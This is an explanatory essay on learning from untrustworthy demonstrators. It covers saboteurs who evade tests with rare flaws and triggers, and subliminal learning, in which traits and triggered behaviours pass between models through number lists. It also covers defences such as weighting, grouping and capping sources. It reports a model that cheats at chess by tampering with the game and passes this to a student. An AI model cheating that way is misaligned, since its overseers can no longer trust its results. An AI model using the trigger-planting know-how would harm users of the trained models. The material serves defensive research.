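A few verified examples can be enough to identify the right candidate. Suppose the right candidate agrees with every verified example, and each of the four wrong ones disagrees with half of them. Seven randomly chosen examples are then enough to eliminate all four with at least 95% confidence. If the wrong candidates disagree with only one example in ten, the robot needs 42, and if they disagree with one in a hundred, it needs about 440. The number depends on how often the candidates differ, however complicated the task is. Rare mistakes therefore take many more examples to rule out than common ones, so a saboteur does best to make his candidate correct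 almost everywhere.

### Failures that no test was looking for

The saboteur can also demonstrate a grip that causes damage the test does not measure. Suppose his grip leaves tiny cracks, and the robots check only whether the glass has broken. Critical learning would then protect them from grips that break the glass, but not from his. Suppose also that each new robot copies a random demonstrator and keeps any grip that passes. If a tenth of the demonstrators are saboteurs and the rest are robots from the previous round, 10% of robots use the bad grip after one round, 52% after seven and 90% after 22.

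A test that sometimes detected the cracks would work far better. If each robot had a 50% chance of detecting them, the share using the bad grip would settle at about 9%. A test can therefore still protect a population if it misses flaws at random, but a saboteur can exploit any flaw that it always misses. Developers could reduce this risk by giving different robots different tests and keeping some of the tests secret.

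Triggered responses are especially hard to test for. If a trigger appears on one object in 10,000, a test with 1,000 randomly chosen objects has a 90% chance of missing it. Testing more randomly chosen objects helps little if the saboteur invented a trigger that never appears by accident.

### Traits that the data does not show

Inspecting demonstrations before training avoids the dangers of trial, but it can fail even when the inspector reads every word. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one AI model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They remove everything except the numbers from its answers, then train a "student", usually a copy of the original model, on the lists. The student may then name cats as its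 favourite animal. The German-speaking model trained on lists of numbers for Michael acquired its habit in a similar way.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that helps to explain this. If the teacher and student start from the same model, a small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student's internal settings towards the teacher's.

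Suppose a model has two settings, a and b, which both start at 0. The sum a + b determines how it continues lists of numbers, and a alone determines how much it likes cats. Making the teacher like cats raises its a to 1, which also changes its numbers. Training the student on those numbers adjusts its settings until a + b equals 1, and since both settings affect the numbers equally, each rises to 0.5. The student now likes cats half as much as the teacher does, although no cat appears in its training data. Its liking for cats would not have changed if it had depended on a setting unrelated to the numbers.

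The most direct risk therefore comes from demonstrators that are AI models related to the learner, because a person who writes a false recipe does not share a language model's internal settings. This risk matters because developers often train new models on the output of existing ones.

Subliminal learning can also transmit behavior that appears only in response to a trigger. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a student on 90,000 lists of numbers from the teacher, containing no names or French. The student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. A test without women's names would have missed this behavior. In another experiment, the teacher tended to cheat at chess by tampering with the game. A student trained on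 the teacher's numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

In both experiments, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to possible next words or numbers, which contain more information than the text alone. Developers can train a student this way with their own models, but someone who publishes only text does not reveal these probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues found that text could be enough for a simpler skill. Training on a teacher's written answers to unrelated questions raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%.

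### How fragile is subliminal learning?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is unstable. Researchers usually study it with LoRA, a training method that saves computing power by adding a small set of adjustable numbers to a model and leaving its original settings unchanged. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest when this set was neither very small nor very large, and that it disappeared when they trained all the model's settings.

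Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student trained on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about animals when it had the same system prompt as in training. With no system prompt, the figure was 13.0%, close to the 8.9% baseline. This dependence makes accidental transfer less likely to matter in practice, but it also makes a hidden trait easier to miss, since a developer who tested that student without the prompt would have seen almost nothing unusual.

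A trait can also remain hidden until the training method changes. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) found datasets that did not pass on the teacher's trait under the usual method but did when the researchers changed how they trained the student. A harmless trial run with one method therefore does not prove that the data is safe with another.

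### Looking for a trait without knowing what it is

Hu, Koyejo and Potts developed a way to find such traits by searching for instructions that would make a model produce the suspicious data. They first adjusted an artificial prompt, made of numbers instead of words, until it fit the data as closely as possible. They then asked the model to put this prompt into words, and they kept the sentences that fit the data best. In 18 of 20 attempts, the instructions named the animal that the teacher had been told to love, which seven standard methods for finding prompts never did.

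Their method also worked on a case much closer to a selective demonstrator. Earlier researchers had shown how to select real human comparisons of answers that happened to agree with a hidden instruction. A model trained on these comparisons can acquire the trait the instruction describes, even though every comparison is genuine. Hu, Koyejo and Potts's method reliably recovered the instruction because it examined the selection as a whole.

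Egan and colleagues instead look at what training changes inside the model. They have one teacher produce data for several tasks, train a separate copy of the student on each, and compare how the copies' settings change. A trait of the teacher should appear to a similar degree in every copy, whereas the skills for each task should vary. Their method divides the average change in each direction by the variance of that change across the copies. Suppose a trait changes by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in three copies, and a skill changes by 2, 5 and 8. The skill has the larger average change, but it scores only 0.8, while the trait scores 150.

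The researchers can then exaggerate the direction with the highest score to see what it does, and remove it if it is harmful. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, this revealed animal preferences that nobody had specified as targets, and removing them hardly affected the model's performance on its tasks.

The method always finds some direction, whether or not a hidden trait exists, so a person still has to judge what that direction means. The method can also miss a trait that appears strongly in some datasets and weakly in others. Egan and colleagues consider this mostly harmless because the student is unlikely to show such a trait reliably. But an unreliable trait could still be enough for a saboteur who needs the robot to misbehave only once, with the antique glass.

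## How should a learner combine these strategies?

A robot picking up a wine glass may know how most people hold one, who rarely breaks them and who has given good advice before. When these clues suggest different grips, it needs a rule for combining them. Researchers have studied rules that use one clue at a time, rules that weigh several together and learners that switch between strategies. The main studies of all three include only honest demonstrators, so their results may not apply to manipulative ones.

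### One clue at a time

In *Beyond existence and aiming outside the laboratory*, McElreath, Bell and colleagues (2008) modelled a learner who looks at three people and adopts the behaviour with the higher average payoff. If the averages are tied, the learner follows the majority.

Suppose the right grip gives a good result three-quarters of the time and the wrong grip a quarter of the time. The model then gives these chances of adopting the right grip:

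| People who use the right grip | Copy one at random | Follow the majority | Compare payoffs only | Compare payoffs, then follow the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 52% | 51% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 85% | 87% |

Falling back on the majority helps a little when most people are right and does little harm when most are wrong, because it only settles ties. In simulated evolution, the combined rule displaced every other strategy when the environment was fairly stable, but comparing payoffs alone did better when it changed more often.

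McElreath and colleagues also tested 163 students, who chose to plant either wheat or potatoes in each of 60 rounds. In each block of 15 rounds, one crop had an average yield of 13 units and the other 10. Students could see the latest choices and yields of the others in their group. Most seemed to compare average yields first and follow the majority when the averages were close.

A saboteur can exploit the order of the steps. Suppose the robot sees two honest people using the right grip and a saboteur using the wrong one. If all three report their results truthfully, the combined rule picks the right grip 89% of the time. If the saboteur always claims a good result, the rule picks the right grip only 56% of the time, because the robot consults the majority only when both honest people also had good results. Following the majority from the start would have picked the right grip every time.

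### Several clues in one decision

Hong, in *Combining Conformist and Payoff Bias in Cultural Evolution*, put both clues into one formula. A learner who has seen two behaviours adopts the first with probability

P(adopt behaviour 1) = (n₁w_n + b₁w_b) / ((n₁ + n₂)w_n + (b₁ + b₂)w_b)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people showing each behaviour, b₁ and b₂ are the payoffs, and w_n and w_b are the weights on numbers and payoffs. A conformist also adds D to the count of the more common behaviour and subtracts D from the other.

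Hong found that a moderate amount of conformity works best, because it lets a rare improvement spread and then helps to complete the change. Suppose each learner looks at three people, the weights are equal, and the payoffs are 1 and 1.5. With no conformity (D = 0), the better behaviour settles at 80% of the population, because some learners keep choosing the other one. With moderate conformity (D = 0.5), it takes over completely from any starting share. With strong conformity (D = 1), it takes over only if it starts above about 29%, and otherwise dies out.

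When Hong let the weights and D evolve, moderate conformity evolved too. Much stronger conformity evolved in Henrich and Boyd's model, where people could also try the behaviours for themselves. Hong's learners know a behaviour's payoff only if somebody they observe has used it, so when a large majority uses one behaviour, they may not learn that another is better.

Errors in observing payoffs are random in this model, but a deliberately false payoff could do far more damage. If two honest people report a payoff of 1 and a saboteur claims 100 for a different grip, a learner with equal weights and D = 0 copies the saboteur 97% of the time. Limiting claimed payoffs to 1.5 reduces this to 45%. A weighted rule therefore needs a limit on every clue that a demonstrator can invent.

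*Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour* describes a third kind of combination, in which learners follow the majority a fixed fraction of the time and copy successful individuals the rest of the time. Animals also seem to combine cues. In *Processing of novel food reveals payoff and rank-biased social learning*, a statistical model with several social cues was better than any single-strategy model at predicting how wild primates handled a new food. Payoffs mattered most, followed by the demonstrator's rank.

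### Switching strategies as conditions change

A fixed combination of strategies can be wrong for the conditions a learner meets. *Meta-control of social learning strategies* (Yaman, Bredeche and colleagues, 2021) studied agents that choose between learning alone, following the majority and copying whoever received the highest reward in the previous round.

They first tested each strategy separately, in a population that also contained individual learners. The agents chose repeatedly between two options with variable rewards, and the better and worse options swapped places halfway through. Individual learners tried a random option 10% of the time.

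When the rewards were easy to tell apart, the two copying strategies ended up doing equally well, and about as well as copying a demonstrator who was always right. When the rewards overlapped heavily, only following the majority did as well as copying that demonstrator, and copying the most successful agent did worse than learning alone. Copying the most successful agent still recovered faster right after the swap, because followers of the majority had to wait until most of the population had found the new best option.

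A learner that copies the top scorer may copy an agent that was just lucky. In one of the uncertain tasks, the better option gave an average reward of 1 with little variation, while the other gave an average of 0.4 with wide variation. If 50 agents use each option, the highest reward comes from the worse option about 98% of the time. Even if only five of 100 agents use the worse option, this happens about a third of the time.

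This is a harsh test of payoff-biased copying. Learners like McElreath and colleagues' would compare the average rewards of the two groups of 50 and almost never choose the worse option. The result shows that copying a single top scorer is unreliable, but not that the majority is a better guide than every kind of payoff information.

Yaman and colleagues then wrote a rule for switching. Agents start by learning alone and return to it whenever the average reward of the apparently best option changes sharply. Otherwise they choose as follows:

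| | Rewards easy to tell apart | Rewards hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| The most common choice also has the best average reward | Follow the majority | Follow the majority |
| It does not | Copy the most successful agent | Learn alone |

The researchers also used a genetic algorithm, which improves solutions by selection and random variation, to search 6,561 possible switching rules. The best rule it found was the same as theirs. Among the 13 strategies tested, this rule generally earned the most reward while using the fewest resources for exploration.

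The switching rule failed when the environment changed gradually, because no single change was large enough to send agents back to learning alone. A small neural network trained to choose between strategies performed better. The switching rule did succeed in mixed populations, where agents with other strategies kept exploring. A fleet of robots that all use the same switching rule would lack that exploration.

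Yaman and colleagues assumed that every agent sees everyone's true choices and rewards. A saboteur who could falsify rewards could interfere with how agents switch strategies. Agents go back to learning alone when the average reward changes by more than 0.15. If 100 agents use the best option, one of them can trigger this by misreporting a reward by slightly more than 15. Using the median reward to detect changes would prevent this.

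### Learning when to copy from reward

A learner can also discover when to copy without being given a rule. Barfuss, Tittel and Mann (2026), in *Learning Together, Better, Faster*, modelled two agents that each guess which of two states the world is in. Each receives a strong or weak signal that may be wrong. One agent, picked at random, guesses first, and the other sees that guess before making its own. Each agent is rewarded for a right guess and penalised for a wrong one.

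When the two states were equally likely, the second agent usually learned to copy when uncertain. It followed the first agent if its own signal was weak and pointed to the other state, but it kept to a strong signal. At one noise level in the model, the first agent's choice works out to be right 69% of the time, a weak signal 61% and a strong signal 82%, so the second agent should trust that choice over a weak signal but not over a strong one.

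Learning together raised the agents' average reward by up to 14%. When one state was more likely than the other, more complicated rules emerged, such as copying only when a weak signal pointed to the less likely state.

Agents with an accurate internal model of their environment usually settled on a strategy about twice as fast when learning together as when learning alone. Agents without one took about twice as long to settle when learning together, though they earned nearly the same reward in about the same time as a lone agent. Learning was much slower near the noise levels at which the best strategy changed, but most of the extra time was spent gaining the last few per cent of reward.

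Both agents received higher rewards for being right, so neither had a reason to mislead the other. An agent that has learned to follow an honest partner would also follow a saboteur until its own rewards fell, and by then it would be too late to save the antique glass.

### How much weight does each source deserve?

The second agent's choices follow a general formula. Suppose sources answer a question with two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and err independently. If the learner knows each source's accuracy p, the best possible rule gives each source the weight

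w = ln(p / (1 − p))

adds up the weights for each answer, and picks the answer with the larger total. Nitzan and Paroush proved this in 1982, as Berend and Kontorovich (2013) explain in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*. In the example above, the first agent's choice has a weight of 0.81, a weak signal 0.46 and a strong signal 1.53.

Suppose an expert who is right 90% of the time recommends a gentle grip. Her weight is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. Three online accounts, each right 70% of the time, recommend a firm grip. Each has a weight of 0.85, and their total of 2.54 exceeds hers. The formula gives the firm grip a 59% chance of being right.

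If one person runs all three accounts and always gives the same answer from each, the second and third add no information. The robot should count all three as one source with a weight of 0.85, which gives the gentle grip a 79% chance of being right.

Even a 5% chance that one person runs all three accounts is enough for the robot to judge the expert's answer more likely. Three independent sources with this record would all be wrong only 2.7% of the time, but one person using three accounts would be wrong 30% of the time.

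A source that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, such as −2.20 for an accuracy of 10%. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) notes that the learner can reverse such a source's advice.

No fixed weight suits a source that changes its behavior. The saboteur's 99% record on mugs gives him a weight of 4.60, but if he plans to lie about the antique, his advice on it should get a negative weight. Reversing his advice would not solve the problem, because he can adapt.

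The formula also needs accurate scores. Berend and Kontorovich point out that when a learner must estimate accuracy from past answers, no rule is best for every set of true accuracies. Short records are especially misleading. Someone who has been right three times out of three has an apparent accuracy of 100% and therefore an infinite weight. A simple correction is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one, which lowers the accuracy to four-fifths and the weight to 1.39.

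### A combined procedure

These results suggest six steps for a robot that learns from demonstrators it cannot fully trust. The table shows how well each step is supported. "Proved" means proved under stated assumptions, and "inferred" means the step follows by argument from other results.

| Step | Status | Support covers deceptive demonstrators? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Group dependent sources | Proved if the groups and accuracies are known; finding the groups is inferred | Only if their accuracy stays fixed |
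| 2. Cap each group's influence | Proved for some rating systems; inferred for demonstrations | Yes |
| 3. Match the context | Tested on people | No |
| 4. Discount motivated claims | Tested on people and language models | Partly |
| 5. Spend checks where errors cost most | Inferred | By argument only |
| 6. Abstain or ask when evidence conflicts | Inferred; tested in simulation only as a return to learning alone | No |

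The procedure as a whole is also an inference, since the evidence for each step comes from a different setting.

The robot should **group dependent sources**. It can look for accounts that share a payment card, people who learned from the same teacher, and AI models from the same family, but it will miss some connections. *MeritRank* (2022) argues that systems open to anyone cannot fully prevent attacks with fake identities and should limit the effect of fakes instead of relying on finding them.

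**The learner should cap each group's influence.** Without a cap, a saboteur with an apparent accuracy of 99.9% has a weight of 6.9, and it takes nine independent people who are each right 70% of the time to outvote him. If each group's weight is capped at 1, two are enough. The cap also wastes knowledge, because two such people can outvote a genuine expert, even though her answer is more likely to be right.

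The cap has to apply to the group. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines a rating system for AI agents that averages the scores users submit. Limiting each score prevents one extreme value from deciding the average, but a large number of permitted scores still can. If an agent has 100 honest ratings averaging 3 out of 5, an attacker can raise the average to 4 by adding 100 ratings of 5.

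Tying influence to money spent can make it useless for an attacker to create new identities. *Anduin* (2026) describes a marketplace for AI agents and proves that an attacker who pays honest providers m dollars in total can add at most m to a rating, no matter how many identities the payments are split across. But the payments buy real services, so an attacker who needed those services anyway gains the influence at no extra cost.

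The robot should weight a demonstrator by her accuracy with similar objects in similar conditions. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time about her own kitchen, but there is a 30% chance that her kitchen needs the opposite grip from the robot's. The chance that her grip is right for the robot is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%, and her weight falls from 2.20 to 0.66. The experiments by Efferson and colleagues support adjusting for similarity, but the information about similarity in those experiments was honest.

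**A learner should discount motivated claims** by an amount that depends on what the person says, so a single score for the person's honesty is not enough. The salesperson from the earlier example earns a commission on pad A and cares equally about the kitchen's benefit and his own. His recommendation of A would have a weight of 2.0 without the commission, but the commission reduces it to about 0.7. If he recommends B and gives up the commission, his advice has a weight of about 3.3.

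**A learner should use its checks where errors would be most expensive.** After the robot has grouped the three accounts, there is still a 21% chance that the gentle grip is wrong. The expected loss is about a fifth of a mug's value if the object is a mug, and about 206 mugs if it is an antique worth 1,000 mugs. A reliable inspection that costs as much as ten mugs is therefore worth paying for only with the antique. The learner can use the same reasoning to decide where to add examples to a trusted set.

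**A learner should abstain or ask when evidence conflicts.** If asking a person is also as bad as losing ten mugs, the robot should handle the antique without asking only if its chance of error is below 1%. That requires a lead of about 4.6 in total weight. Two independent experts who are each 90% accurate provide only 4.4, and any cap on their influence makes 4.6 harder to reach.

Conflict between sources can also show that the weights are wrong. Two independent sources that are each right 99% of the time should disagree on only about 2% of questions. If they disagree on 10%, at least one score is too high or a source's behaviour has changed. The robot should then find out why before it relies on either source again.

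### How would a manipulator respond?

A saboteur who knows the procedure can try to defeat each step. To avoid grouping, he can give his accounts different writing styles and have them disagree about things that do not matter to him. He can also make honest people look dependent on his accounts. If he uses several accounts to repeat the expert's wording, the robot may group her with them and limit her influence. Dated records of who gave an answer first would help, as would keeping her earlier answers separate from the copies.

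*Deliberative Curation* (2026) gives new identities a very small weight and increases it only after their contributions pass review, but it acknowledges that enough new identities could still outweigh established users. At a weight of 0.1 each, 23 new accounts would outweigh the expert. Making each account wait does little to stop a patient manipulator, who can open them all today and use them next year. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) concludes that limits on activity, and penalties larger than the rewards for good conduct, work only if identities cost something.

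One possible cost is a refundable deposit. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* suggests that each user could pay enough in advance to cover any damage they might do. This could deter a saboteur if his gain is smaller than the deposit and the damage is sure to be found. If an inspector finds hidden damage only one time in five, the deposit must exceed £5,000 to deter a saboteur who gains £1,000 from a lie. Few honest kitchen workers could afford that, so large deposits would drive away useful demonstrators too.

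The steps that use context and motive depend on information he may be able to fake. He can fake similarity, or hide his commission by having a friend give the advice. He can also spread a false rumour that the expert is being paid, which would lead the robot to give her advice less weight even though the advice hasn't changed. An accusation also comes from a source with a motive, so the robot should weigh it as it weighs advice.

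If the demonstrator knows which advice the robot checks, he will lie about something else, so the designers should choose some checks at random, with a higher chance of checking advice about valuable objects. They should also compare what is at stake with his total record, since the losses from many small unchecked lies could add up to more than the antique is worth.

Finally, he may try to make the robot useless by contradicting everyone, so that it keeps stopping to ask. If the person who answers gets tired and starts approving requests without looking, he gets a second chance to manipulate the robot. But each careful answer shows which source was wrong, so the robot can give less weight to a group that repeatedly causes unnecessary questions. The designers can also limit how many questions each group may trigger. Once a group reaches the limit, the robot should ignore that group's objections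 to routine work but still ask before handling the antique.
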